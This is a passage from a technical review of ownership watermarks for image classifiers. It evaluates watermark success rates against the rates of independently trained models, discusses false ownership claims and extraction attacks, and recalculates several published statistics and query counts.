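MAT's high rate probably comes from ambiguous images. Luan and colleagues give the example of an image that the owner's original model rates 51% likely to be a car and 49% likely to be a truck. The owner labels it "truck" and trains the model to predict that label. A competitor's model, trained on slightly different data or with different settings, could easily predict "truck" anyway. The realistic chance level for such an image is about one half, however many classes the model has. The kinds of trigger Luan and colleagues tested include deterministically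 chosen images near class boundaries. This appears to describe MAT and would fit its 45.40% rate.

The strength of a given WSR as evidence therefore depends on what independent models score on the same watermark. In one test by Luan and colleagues, a stolen copy of the CIFAR-10 model with the MAT watermark scored 44.49%. That is no evidence of copying, because independent models average 45.40% on MAT. In another test, a copy of the model with MEA-Defender also scored 45.40%, which is strong evidence of copying because it is more than thirty times what independent models score on that watermark.

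The correction for guessing separates these cases when it uses $b$, the measured rate of independent models, but not when it uses $1/c$. The table applies both versions to four stolen copies from the CIFAR-10 results.

| Stolen copy | Plain WSR | Independent models | Corrected with $1/c$ | Corrected with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE, D-DAE attack | 18.93% | 0.52% | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| MEA-Defender, retraining on the model's answers | 45.40% | 1.40% | 39.3% | 44.6% |
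| MAT, lowest-scoring copy | 44.49% | 45.40% | 38.3% | 0% |
| MAT, D-DAE attack | 64.45% | 45.40% | 60.5% | 34.9% |

The EWE copy has almost the same WSR as the earlier example, where the standard correction for chance matches reduced 19% to 10%. But independent models hardly ever show EWE's mark, so here the correction discards about half of the real signal. It would also be wrong to apply it to the published EWE tables, because Jia and colleagues have already subtracted the unmarked model's rate.

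A careful owner could still use MAT to detect copies, especially where the gap between copies and independent models is large. Copies made by the other five attacks had watermark success rates between 49.82% and 64.45%, which is 4 to 19 points above the average independent model. But a fixed threshold could flag independent models as stolen. Lv and colleagues infer theft at 30% for their own watermark, and the average independent model exceeded that level on all three datasets.

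Luan and colleagues conclude that a watermark test should determine whether a suspected model behaves more like the marked model or an innocent one, and they propose a statistical ratio for this comparison. Regardless of the ratio used, a high WSR means only that the suspected model resembles the marked one on the triggers, and independent models may resemble it just as closely.

### Which independent models to test

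A single independent model might match or miss the trigger labels by chance, so Luan and colleagues trained five for each comparison, each with a different architecture (ResNet-50, VGG16, AlexNet and two transformers, ViT and Swin). They report the mean WSR and its standard deviation. For MAT on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only 2.07 points, which suggests that the high rate comes from the triggers and not from one unusual network.

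Some of the other reported spreads cannot be right. For five rates that are all zero or more, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{5}$ times the average. On CIFAR-10 the limit is therefore 1.43 points for the margin-based watermark and 1.16 for EWE, but the reported values are 1.52 and 1.64, so they must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The gap between averages of about 1% and 45% is too large for this to matter, but the published spreads are a weak basis for estimating how high an independent model might score by chance.

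That highest score matters more than the average to a developer accused of copying. If four independent models score 0% and a fifth scores 20%, the average is 4%, which understates the fifth developer's risk of a false accusation. Averaging over architectures could also hide systematic differences between them. A competitor is likely to use a popular architecture and popular public data, perhaps the same as the owner's, and the resulting model may share more mistakes with the owner's model than a very different network would. An evaluation would be more convincing if it gave the result for each independent model, including at least one with the same architecture and training data as the protected model.

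Owners who add a watermark by further training already have an unmarked model, the version saved just before that step. Luan and colleagues point out that this version can serve as the benign reference for EWE and MAT, whereas the margin-based watermark and MEA-Defender require the owner to train another model. However, the saved version can give a badly misleading baseline. In the car-and-truck example, it still gives the original prediction, "car", which does not match the watermark. On a trigger set made entirely of such images, it would score 0%, while independently trained models might score close to 50%.

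Testing several independent models also lets the owner examine the triggers one by one. An average of 45% could mean that all the models match on the same 45% of the triggers, or that each trigger is close to a toss-up and every model matches on a different 45%. In the first case, the owner can drop the triggers that match and keep a smaller set that independent models almost never match. In the second, screening with one model would achieve almost nothing, because the next model would still match about 45% of the remaining triggers.

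An owner can also choose bad triggers by mistake. Jia and colleagues describe an owner who adds a horizontal line near the top of images of the digit 1 and labels them "7". The line makes the 1 look like a 7, so a model without the watermark may well classify it as a 7, and the owner could accuse an innocent developer in good faith. To avoid this, Jia and colleagues compute where on the image to place the mark. They can also adjust the finished triggers so that a separate, clean model is less confident in the watermark's label.

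### Inputs that resemble the triggers

Lv and colleagues also report a watermark false positive rate (WFPR) for MEA-Defender, measured on the marked model and on copies extracted from it. They take images from the same two classes that make up the secret composites, cars and aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 case, and combine them in ways that the owner did not use. The WFPR is the share of these wrong composites that a model labels "bird". It does not measure the share of innocent models that the test wrongly flags, or the rate at which innocent models show the mark.

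Jia and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the rate at which an unmarked model gives the watermark's label to the real triggers. The two measures differ in both the model and the inputs.

| Model | The owner's real triggers | Similar inputs made differently |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model or stolen copy | Watermark success rate | WFPR of Lv and colleagues |
| Independent model | False positive rate of Jia and colleagues | Success rate of false watermarks on clean models |

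Lv and colleagues also tested false watermarks on 200 clean and 200 marked models across several datasets and architectures. They combined images from pairs of classes and recorded how often a model consistently assigned the composites to some third class. The rate was always below 30%. For the clean models, this is a reasonable substitute for testing the real triggers, since a model trained without the watermark should not respond to the owner's secret combination differently from any other. The test is still indirect, and the 1.40% that Luan and colleagues measured with MEA-Defender's real triggers is more directly relevant to an ownership claim.

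The WFPR measures how well MEA-Defender's extra training on wrong composites hides the mark. If the training failed, a stranger could discover the mark and use it to claim the model. With this training, the WFPR was 5.32% on the marked model and 5.26% on the copy. Without it, the rates were 51.68% and 48.10%. The training had little effect on the other measures. The marked model's WSR was 100% in both cases, and its accuracy was 81.92% with the training and 81.37% without it.

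Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, treat the same concern as a general property they call specificity. A watermark is specific if only the original trigger pattern, or something extremely close to it, produces the watermark's label. They call patterns that differ from the original but still work "approximate keys". They distinguish specificity from integrity, which requires that a test not identify independently trained models as marked.

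To measure specificity, Qiu and colleagues add random noise to the trigger pattern and look for the strength at which the marked model is about to change its answer. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, they repeatedly update it by

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \eta\,\big(p_{\text{mark}} - p_{\text{next}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{mark}}$ is the model's probability for the watermark's label, $p_{\text{next}}$ is the highest probability among the other classes and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. While the watermark's label is clearly ahead, the difference is positive and the noise grows. It stops growing when the two probabilities are equal. The score, Spec, is the value of $\sigma$ at that point, calculated over all the trigger samples. A lower Spec means a more specific watermark.

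Qiu and colleagues measured ten existing watermarks on CIFAR-10, all with a WSR of 100% on the marked model. Their Spec values ranged from 0.0371 to 0.3862. Qiu and colleagues' own method, SEW, trains the model on noisy versions of the trigger pattern with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore them. This lowered Spec from 0.3569 to 0.0364. The trigger pattern is a patch of 6 × 6 pixels with three colour values each, or 108 numbers, so the volume of the region that might contain approximate keys scales with the 108th power of Spec. By this calculation, SEW reduced the volume by a factor of about $10^{107}$. The improvement is smaller than this factor suggests, because in 108 dimensions even halving Spec reduces the volume by a factor of more than $10^{32}$.

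SEW's extra training helped the watermark survive one removal attack, which reconstructs approximate keys from the model's weights and trains the model to stop responding to them. The attack reduced the watermark success rate to 2.67% for the version without the extra training, but left it at 98.67% for SEW.

Small changes to the image can hide a highly specific watermark. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs of a SEW model, its WSR fell from 100% to 15%. Its accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 92.97% to 62.56%, so a thief who added this noise to every query would offer a much less accurate service.

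It is less clear how specificity affects extraction. Qiu and colleagues excluded extraction attacks because they studied published models whose weights anyone can download. Xu and colleagues argue that a mark reaches the copy through ordinary images that resemble the triggers. If so, a mark that disappears as soon as the input departs from the exact pattern might leave nothing for the copy to learn. MEA-Defender suggests that a mark can be specific and still survive extraction, since it rejects most wrong composites and often survives. But Spec measures resistance to pixel noise, and splicing a car and an aeroplane in another way is different from adding noise to the original composite, so rejecting wrong composites does not guarantee a good Spec result, or vice versa.

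Neither Spec nor the WFPR involves an independent model. An ambiguous car-or-truck image could have an excellent Spec because the marked model changes its prediction after very little noise, yet half of all independent models could still label it "truck".

### False claims by a dishonest owner

So far we have assumed an honest owner, who chooses triggers that independent models should not match. A dishonest owner would choose triggers that independent models do match. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, argue that most ownership tests concentrate on suspects who try to hide a theft and neglect dishonest accusers. They show that an accuser can win false claims against independent models under several common schemes.

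The method relies on transferable adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. It is transferable if other models, trained separately, make the same mistake. An accuser who presents such inputs as a secret trigger set will find a high WSR even on independent models. The WSR is measured correctly, but the triggers are chosen to mislead. Liu and Zhang argue that preventing this deception is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples in general.

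Honest owners use a similar technique. Jia and colleagues adjust their triggers with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most affects a model's answer. They use it to make a clean model less likely to give the watermark's label, but a dishonest accuser can use it to make an independent model more likely to give that label. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that this simple method was enough to falsely claim some independent models, and notes that stronger attacks exist. That work concerns fingerprints, which identify a model by its existing behaviour on chosen inputs rather than by a mark the owner trained into it, but watermarks have the same weakness.

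The cryptographic commitment that Adi and colleagues require proves only that the accuser fixed the triggers in advance, so it does not prevent false ownership claims. *FIT-Print* defines an attack in which a malicious developer registers fraudulent inputs and claims models that others register later. These inputs fool many models, so the developer does not need to know in advance whom to accuse.

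Szyller's reliability requirement for DAWN has two conditions. A positive result must mean, with high confidence, that the suspected model is a copy, and nobody should be able to construct a watermark that gives a positive result for a model that isn't one. Measuring the watermark success rate (WSR) of independent models directly checks the first condition. It helps with the second only if the accuser does not control the comparison. An accuser who supplies the independent models could choose or train them to resist the triggers of a fraudulent watermark, which would make a high WSR on the suspected model look like proof of theft.

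Whoever judges the claim would therefore have to train or select the independent models and keep them secret until the accuser has committed to the triggers. Some fraud might still succeed, because adversarial examples often transfer better between similar models. An accuser could design triggers for one popular architecture and hope that the judge's models are different. This would be harder if the judge included models that resemble the accused one in both architecture and training data.

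## From a success rate to an ownership claim

An owner who measures a watermark success rate (WSR) of 24% on a competitor's model still has to decide whether to accuse the competitor. Statisticians treat this decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspected model does not contain the watermark and matches the triggers' labels only as often as an innocent model would. The owner rejects it if an innocent model would be very unlikely to produce so many matches.

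The owner can accuse an innocent developer (a false positive, with probability $\alpha$) or miss a stolen copy (a false negative, with probability $\beta$). A stricter rule lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, while using more triggers allows the owner to lower both.

Suppose a watermark has 100 triggers, with labels drawn at random from ten classes. An innocent model matches each label with probability 0.1, so it averages 10 matches, but it gets 15 or more about 7% of the time. To keep $\alpha$ at or below 0.0001, the owner must require at least 24 matches. A stolen copy with a true WSR of 30% falls short of this threshold about 8% of the time, so $\beta$ is about 0.08. With 200 triggers and the same limit on $\alpha$, that copy would fall short of the new threshold less than 0.1% of the time.

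### Fixed and estimated thresholds

Some researchers use a fixed threshold instead of calculating one for each case. Lv and colleagues based their 30% threshold for MEA-Defender on their tests of false watermarks, which included 200 clean models. Luan and colleagues say it is standard practice to count a watermark as removed once its WSR is 30% or lower.

The experiment behind the 30% threshold cannot establish a very low false positive rate. If none of 200 independent clean models crosses a threshold, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That is 150 times the $\alpha$ of 0.0001 that Xu and colleagues use as an example.

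The 30% threshold can also be far too strict. One of the stolen CIFAR-10 copies that Luan and colleagues made from a model with MEA-Defender had a WSR of 27.50%, while independent models averaged 1.40%. An owner who followed the 30% rule would not identify this copy as stolen.

Applying the same threshold to other watermarks causes worse problems. In Luan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the protected model with the EWE watermark had a WSR of 26.88%, so the owner's model would count as unmarked. With MAT, the average independent model has a WSR above 30%, as the previous section described.

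In *SoK*, a survey of eleven watermarks, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) estimated a separate threshold for each watermark and dataset, because the papers they surveyed did not explain how to set one. For each watermark, they generated 100 random trigger sets (or other secret keys) of length 100 and tested them on unmarked models, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then fitted a normal distribution to the resulting rates and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time.

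| Watermark | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 7.17% | 0.18% |
| Adi and colleagues | 15.04% | 0.66% |
| DAWN | 16.41% | 0.61% |
| EWE | 5.18% | 16.38% |
| Frontier Stitching | 53.30% | 71.64% |

The thresholds for the watermark of Adi and colleagues are close to what guessing would give. With ten classes and 100 triggers, random guesses match 10% of the trigger labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and exceed about 14.9% only 5% of the time. With 1,000 triggers, the same calculation gives 11.6%. A threshold therefore depends on the number of triggers as well as on the watermark and dataset.

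Frontier Stitching needs a much higher threshold because its triggers carry their correct labels. The owner alters images, some of which fool the model and some of which don't, and trains the model to classify all of them correctly. Lukas and colleagues point out that training a model to resist altered images in general, a common security measure, may raise its score on these triggers even if its developer has never seen the owner's model. The unmarked models used to set the threshold should therefore include some trained this way.

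The normal distribution fits poorly when matches are very rare. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, a threshold of 0.66% means one match in 100 triggers is enough for an accusation. A model that matches each label with probability 0.1% gets at least one match 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%.

Even if the 5% error rate were accurate, it would be too high for most accusations. An owner who tested 1,000 innocent services would expect to accuse 50 of them. Lukas and colleagues needed the thresholds to compare how well watermarks survive attacks, and 5% is more reasonable for that.

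To plot different watermarks on one scale, they convert each measured rate $x$ to a score that equals 0.5 at the threshold $\theta$ and 1 at a perfect match. Their formula simplifies to

$$S(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-x}{2(1-\theta)}\right).$$

The lower half of this scale is easy to misread. For EWE on CIFAR-10, a copy that matches no triggers has a score of $1 - 1/(2 \times 0.9482) = 0.47$. None of the watermark has survived in that copy, but a reader might take the score to mean that nearly half of it has.

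### How many queries a claim needs

A watermark with a low WSR can still support a claim if the owner submits enough triggers. Xu and colleagues calculate the number needed as

$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_\beta)^2}{d^2},$$

where $Z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$, and $d$ is the effect size, for which they use the WSR. In their example, $\alpha = 0.0001$ gives $Z_{\alpha/2} = 3.891$ and $\beta = 0.01$ gives $Z_\beta = 2.326$. The square of the sum is 38.65, so for a WSR of 0.1

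$$N = \frac{2 \times 38.65}{0.01} = 7{,}730.$$

According to the formula, the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the WSR, so halving the WSR quadruples it. They instead describe the number as growing exponentially as the WSR falls.

The published query counts do not all come from the same formula. On the bird dataset CUB-200, the paper lists 590 queries for Neural Honeytrace's lowest measured WSR, 25.6%, and 150,978 for EWE's lowest, 1.6%. Both counts equal $38.65/d^2$, without the factor 2, which would make them 1,180 and 301,956. But the abstract reports a reduction from 193,252 queries to 1,857, and those counts fit the formula with the factor 2, for success rates of 2% and 20.4%.

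The factor 2 belongs in a comparison of two groups with $N$ measurements each, such as the answers of a suspected model and those of an independent model. It is not needed when the owner compares the suspected model with a known rate. The ratio between two watermarks' query counts stays the same if every entry omits the factor, but changes if only one of the two counts includes it.

The larger problem is using the WSR as $d$. In this formula, $d$ should be a standardised effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of a single measurement. For a watermark, the difference is between the suspected model's match rate and the match rate of innocent models. A single measurement is either a match or a miss, so if a match has probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is at most 0.5, and is 0.125 at a rate of 1.6%. Using the WSR as $d$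 treats the standard deviation as 1 and the innocent rate as zero.

Ignoring the WSR of innocent models can make a useless watermark look efficient. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Luan and colleagues, independent models have a WSR of 45.40% on MAT. For a suspected model with the same WSR, the formula with the factor 2 gives 375 queries, but no number of queries could distinguish that model from an innocent one by WSR.

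A one-sided test of proportions uses the innocent rate. It is one-sided because only a rate above the innocent level supports a claim. With $p_0$ for the innocent rate and $p_1$ for the copy's true rate, the number of queries is approximately

$$N = \left(\frac{Z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + Z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

For EWE's 1.6% on CUB-200, take $p_0$ as 0.5%, the rate of uniform guessing among 200 classes. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.01$ as before, $Z_\alpha$ is 3.719 and

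$$N = \left(\frac{3.719 \times 0.0705 + 2.326 \times 0.1255}{0.011}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}540.$$

This is about a sixtieth of the published 150,978. The table repeats the calculation for Neural Honeytrace's lowest rate and for MEA-Defender's lowest rate on the same dataset, 4%. All entries except the published 590 and 150,978 are recalculations, not figures from Xu and colleagues. The last column uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation, a difference that matters when matches are rare.

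| WSR of the copy | $77.3/d^2$ | $38.65/d^2$ | Test of proportions, approximate | Test of proportions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | 1,180 | 590 | 26 | 36 |
| 4.0% | 48,313 | 24,156 | 420 | about 500 |
| 1.6% | 301,956 | 150,978 | 2,540 | about 2,800 |

In these cases, EWE needs about 80 times as many queries as Neural Honeytrace, down from 256 times. A competitor might well notice or block 150,000 unusual queries, but 2,800 could be spread over a few days.

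These numbers depend heavily on the innocent rate. If independent models matched 1% of EWE's triggers instead of 0.5%, the number of queries needed to identify a copy that matches 1.6% would rise from about 2,540 to about 12,200. If independent models also matched 1.6%, no number of queries would be enough. DAWN's lowest rate on CUB-200 was 0.24%, which is below the assumed guessing level, so more queries would not help there either.

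The copy's rate is also uncertain. The CUB-200 rates that Xu and colleagues report for EWE are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test with 500 triggers. If so, 1.6% is 8 matches, where guessing would give 2.5 on average. An independently trained model would get 8 or more about 0.4% of the time. This is suggestive but falls well short of what an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 requires, and the copy's true rate could easily be 1% or 3%.

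### When a low success rate is conclusive

A low WSR can be overwhelming evidence if innocent models almost never match. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, designed a watermark for owners who no longer have the training data. The out-of-distribution (OoD) image is one large photograph, such as a busy street scene. The owner crops, rotates and recolours parts of it to make thousands of small images, then adds a trigger pattern to a tenth of them. The owner trains the existing model to give the images with the trigger a chosen label and to repeat its earlier answers on the rest, which helps it stay accurate.

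The extraction attack queried the protected models with small ImageNet pictures and trained copies on the soft labels. The watermark survived well in most cases, with a watermark success rate (WSR) above 90% on both CIFAR-10 copies. It did worst on a CIFAR-100 model marked with an invisible pattern, where the WSR was 58.34% on the protected model and only 6.22% on the copy. The copy's WSR was still about 300 times that of the unmarked model, which was 0.02%.

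An exact binomial test measures how strong this evidence is. If an innocent model matches each of $n$ triggers independently with probability $b$, the probability that it gets at least $k$ matches is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, b^i (1-b)^{n-i}.$$

This probability is the p-value, and the owner rejects the null hypothesis if it is at most $\alpha$. Yu and colleagues found that 450 triggers were enough for a reliable measurement in a CIFAR-10 test. If the owner also used 450 triggers here, 6.22% would be 28 matches. With $b = 0.0002$, the expected number of matches under the null hypothesis is 0.09, and the p-value is about $10^{-59}$.

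The unmarked rate of 0.02% comes from the owner's model before marking, and independently trained models may match more often. With $b = 0.01$, the rate of uniform guessing among 100 classes, the p-value is still about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. The 28 matches in 450 would remain significant at $\alpha = 0.0001$ until $b$ reached about 2.8%, 140 times the measured rate. These p-values are recalculations that assume independent triggers.

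Yu and colleagues used a different test, comparing the logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) of the copy and the unmarked model with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They considered ownership established if the p-value was below 0.05. The copy with a WSR of 6.22% had a p-value of 0.0019. A copy of a CIFAR-100 model marked with another pattern had a much higher WSR, 70.40%, but its p-value was 0.0059, which is weaker evidence by this test.

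This is possible because the t-test's null hypothesis is that the two models' logits have the same distribution. The test does not measure how often the copy gives the watermark's label. A competitor's independently trained model could also violate the null hypothesis, since a different architecture or training method can change the scale of the logits. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the suspected model differs from one particular unmarked model, which is much weaker than showing that it came from the marked one.

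### Triggers and models that are not independent

The binomial test treats each trigger as independent evidence. This is doubtful for the single-image watermark, because all its triggers are crops of one photograph with the same pattern added. If an independently trained model gives one crop the watermark's label, it may well give every similar crop the same label.

Suppose, for example, that 450 crops provide only as much information as 45 independent triggers, and round the 28 matches to 3 in 45. With an innocent rate of 0.02%, the p-value is about $10^{-7}$, which is still conclusive. With an innocent rate of 1%, it is about 0.01, which is too high to claim ownership at $\alpha = 0.0001$. An owner can reduce this problem by using several unrelated photographs.

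Random labels solve this problem more thoroughly. If the owner draws each trigger's label independently and uniformly from all $c$ classes, before seeing the suspected model, an innocent model matches each label with probability $1/c$, and the matches are independent even if the triggers are nearly identical. The scheme of Adi and colleagues is close to this, since it draws each label at random from all the classes except the correct one. EWE, MEA-Defender and the single-image watermark give all their triggers the same label, so their owners have to measure how often innocent models output that label on the triggers and consider how similar the triggers are.

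Innocent models also differ from one another, and using more triggers does not reduce that variation. On ImageNet, the five independent models of Luan and colleagues averaged 4.62% on the margin-based watermark, with a standard deviation of 3.05 points between models. Suppose a suspected model scores 10% on 1,000 triggers. In a binomial test against a fixed rate of 4.62%, this would be extremely strong evidence, because the score is about 8 standard errors above that rate. But it is less than 2 standard deviations above the average independent model, so an innocent model might reach it fairly often.

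The thresholds of Lukas and colleagues are better in this respect because they come from many models and many trigger sets, but 30 models are too few to measure directly something that happens once in 10,000 cases. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 innocent models would cross the threshold, an owner would need to test about 30,000 of them and find none above it. Any smaller experiment has to assume a shape for the distribution, such as the normal curve. For watermarks without random labels, a claimed $\alpha$ of 0.0001 therefore usually describes chance variation between triggers and gives little information about variation between models.

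### The ratio r

The ratio that Luan and colleagues propose compares the suspected model with both a marked and an unmarked model. All three classify the same triggers. A chi-square test then measures whether the labels from the suspected model are associated with those from the marked model. It counts how often each pair of labels occurs and compares the counts with what would be expected if the two models' answers were unrelated. A small p-value, $p_w$, indicates a strong association. The same test with the unmarked model gives $p_b$, and the result is

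$$r = \frac{p_w}{p_b}.$$

An $r$ below 1 means the evidence of association is stronger for the marked model. Luan and colleagues interpret a smaller $r$ as a higher likelihood of theft.

Because the ratio includes a comparison with an unmarked model, it prevents an accusation based on triggers that innocent models also match. For the CIFAR-10 copy with a WSR of 44.49% on MAT, $p_w$ was $10^{-18}$, which would look like overwhelming evidence of theft on its own, but $p_b$ was $10^{-115}$, so the copy's answers were even more strongly associated with those of the unmarked model.

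However, the same value of $r$ can correspond to different degrees of similarity, because p-values also depend on the number of triggers. If an owner doubles the trigger set and every pair of labels keeps the same share of the triggers, both chi-square statistics double and both p-values become much smaller. One copy of the model with the margin-based watermark had $p_w = 10^{-30}$ and $p_b = 10^{-8}$, so $r = 10^{-22}$. With twice as many triggers, the p-values would fall to roughly $10^{-60}$ and $10^{-16}$ or lower, and $r$ to $10^{-44}$ or lower, although the models would be as similar as before. Values of $r$ are therefore comparable only if they come from equally large trigger sets with similar numbers of labels.

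A rule such as "accuse if $r$ is below 1" is a threshold, although Luan and colleagues present $r$ as a way to avoid choosing one by hand. The rule's false positive rate, meaning how often it would accuse an innocent developer, is unknown because their results give $r$ only for stolen copies.

They do show that it would miss many thefts. The CIFAR-10 copy with a WSR of 27.50% on MEA-Defender had $p_w = 10^{-3}$ and $p_b = 10^{-46}$, so $r$ was $10^{43}$ and the copy counted as innocent. This is probably because a copy with part of the watermark gives ordinary answers to the remaining triggers, and an unmarked model gives many of the same answers. The copy can then resemble the unmarked model more than the marked one, even though it shows the watermark about twenty times as often as independent models do. The comparison with independent models is the relevant one for an ownership claim.

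The standard chi-square test does not work for some watermarks. MEA-Defender normally gives every trigger the same label, and the marked CIFAR-10 model in these tests had a WSR of 100%. If the marked model labels every trigger "bird", its outputs do not vary, so the test cannot measure association. Since Luan and colleagues report very small values of $p_w$ for this watermark, they must have used triggers with several labels or a different form of the test.

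Some of the published ratios also don't match the p-values beside them, so one or the other must be wrong. The ratios divide powers of ten, so they can be checked by subtracting the exponents. Of 52 published ratios, 33 match the division exactly and 14 differ by one in the exponent, which rounding can explain. The other five are listed below. MEBooster is an existing extraction attack, and SSLExtraction is the attack that Luan and colleagues introduce.

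| Dataset and watermark | Attack | $p_w$ | $p_b$ | Published $r$ | $p_w / p_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAT | D-DAE | $10^{-54}$ | $10^{-102}$ | $10^{-48}$ | $10^{48}$ |
| CIFAR-10, EWE | MEBooster | $10^{-28}$ | $10^{-65}$ | $10^{-37}$ | $10^{37}$ |
| ImageNet, EWE | MEBooster | $10^{-35}$ | $10^{-35}$ | $10^{-35}$ | 1 |
| ImageNet, MEA-Defender | SSLExtraction | $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-93}$ | $10^{-91}$ | $10^{92}$ |
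| MNIST, MAT | SSLExtraction | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-102}$ | $10^{96}$ | $10^{84}$ |

The first four errors change the verdict. In three of them, the published ratio indicates theft but the recalculated ratio indicates innocence. In the fourth, the ImageNet test of EWE, the recalculated ratio supports neither conclusion. A misplaced minus sign would explain the two CIFAR-10 errors and, allowing for rounding, the MEA-Defender error.

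The success rates support the recalculated ratio for MEA-Defender on ImageNet. That copy had a WSR of 5.84%, and independent models averaged 3.86% with a standard deviation of 2.58 points, so the copy looks like an independent model. For MAT on CIFAR-10, the success rates contradict the recalculated ratio. The copy made with D-DAE had a WSR of 64.45%, which is 19 points, or about nine standard deviations, above the average for independent models. The published ratio is apparently a misprint, but it leads to the correct conclusion that the model was stolen, while the recalculated ratio would lead to the stolen copy being classified as independent.

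With the corrections, $r$ is below 1 for only 11 of the 24 stolen copies in the CIFAR-10 tests. Some of the other 13 had lost the watermark almost completely, and no test based on the triggers could have identified them. But the 13 also include the MEA-Defender copy with a success rate of 27.50% and the EWE copies with 18.93% and 23.50%, all far above the rates of independent models. Comparing success rates directly would have given the owner strong grounds for a claim in all three cases.

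## How watermark success trades off against the accuracy of the stolen copy

An ownership claim depends on the watermark success rate (WSR) of the stolen copy, and the copy can learn the watermark only from the answers the thief collects from the protected model. For the watermark to carry over, those answers must contain some trace of it, which can reduce the accuracy of both the protected model and the copy.

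A stronger watermark may make the protected model less accurate. The owner sets this trade-off by choosing how to train the model or alter its answers, and can measure the result before any theft. A stronger watermark may also come with a less accurate copy. Whether it does depends partly on the query images and training method the thief chooses.

### Altered answers and shared features

DAWN sacrifices accuracy on a few queries by returning wrong labels, and a copy trained on the answers memorises some of these labels as a watermark. Because the wrong labels change the top class, a thief who discards the probabilities still copies the watermark. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Xu and colleagues, DAWN's watermark success rate was 49.11% after the plain KnockoffNet attack and 49.44% with hard labels, both close to the maximum of about 50% in that set-up.

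The Smoothing attack reduced DAWN's watermark success rate to 6.45% and barely changed the copy's accuracy (85.06%, against 85.44% for the plain attack). It averages three answers per image, so two unaltered answers probably outweigh one false one, but it requires three times as many queries.

The other schemes keep their triggers secret, so the copy has to learn about them from different images. EWE, the method of Jia and colleagues, trains the network to use the same internal features for triggers as for ordinary images of the watermark's class. It measures the overlap with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which compares an image's distance to its own group with its distance to all the images. The loss is low when triggers and ordinary images form separate clusters and high when they mix. The owner minimises

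$$L_{\text{class}} - \kappa \sum_{l} S_l,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $S_l$ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer $l$ of the network, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The minus sign rewards overlap.

On handwritten digits, this raised the copy's WSR from 0.31% to 65.68% and lowered protected accuracy only from 99.03% to 98.91%. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, from 7.83% to 18.74%, with standard deviations above 12 points. In the same 2020 paper, Jia and colleagues trained many models with different settings and found that the most accurate ones tended to have weaker watermarks. The largest loss of accuracy, 3.3 points on pictures of clothing, came with a ResNet, a network whose shortcuts carry a layer's input directly to its output. Jia and colleagues argue that these shortcuts keep triggers apart from ordinary images, so forcing them together makes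 the network confuse classes.

### Triggers made from ordinary images

Composite Backdoor, originally an attack, splices two ordinary images together and gives the result a third label. For example, a composite of a car and an aeroplane is labelled "bird". A thief's queries will often contain cars and aeroplanes, so the stolen copy is often trained on the parts of the trigger, even if not on the combination.

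MEA-Defender uses the same kind of trigger and adds a second training goal. The model must label the composite "bird", but its output should also stay close to its outputs for cars and for aeroplanes. The two goals conflict, so Lv and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the weight of each goal during training. They also tested each goal alone on CIFAR-10.

| Training goal for the triggers | Protected accuracy | WSR, protected model | Extracted accuracy | WSR, stolen copy |
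|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to cars and aeroplanes | 81.34% | 0.57% | 80.62% | 1.08% |
| Answer "bird" (Composite Backdoor) | 82.50% | 80.80% | 80.76% | 26.95% |
| Both (MEA-Defender) | 81.07% | 100.00% | 81.06% | 76.20% |

The protected accuracy of the owner's model was 1.43 points lower with MEA-Defender than with Composite Backdoor, but the stolen copy's watermark success rate was 49 points higher and its accuracy was slightly higher.

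Lv and colleagues explain that the trained model places the composites among real birds, so a thief who copies how it handles birds also copies the watermark. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the additional goal helps so much. By their own account, the "bird" goal moves the composites there, and Composite Backdoor has that goal too.

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splices four images into each trigger instead of two. It groups the classes by their features and takes one representative class from each of four groups, so that the triggers cover more of what the model has learned. The watermark's label is the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for these triggers. During training, an extra loss pulls images with the same label together, including the triggers, and pushes images with different labels apart.

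DeepTracer also selects its triggers after training. The owner makes a practice copy and keeps only triggers that work on both the protected model and the practice copy but fail on an unmarked model. Of these, the owner uses the ones that the practice copy labels most confidently. This can raise the WSR on real copies without lowering accuracy, because selection changes only the test triggers. A WSR measured on selected triggers is therefore hard to compare with one measured on every trigger a scheme produces.

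*ComMark* hides the trigger in how an image is compressed. The owner removes fine detail, much as JPEG compression does, and gives all the compressed images one label. Training includes cropped, blurred and otherwise altered images, so the mark survives such changes and ordinary editing does not trigger it. As in DeepTracer, an additional loss draws images with the same label together.

### Neural Honeytrace

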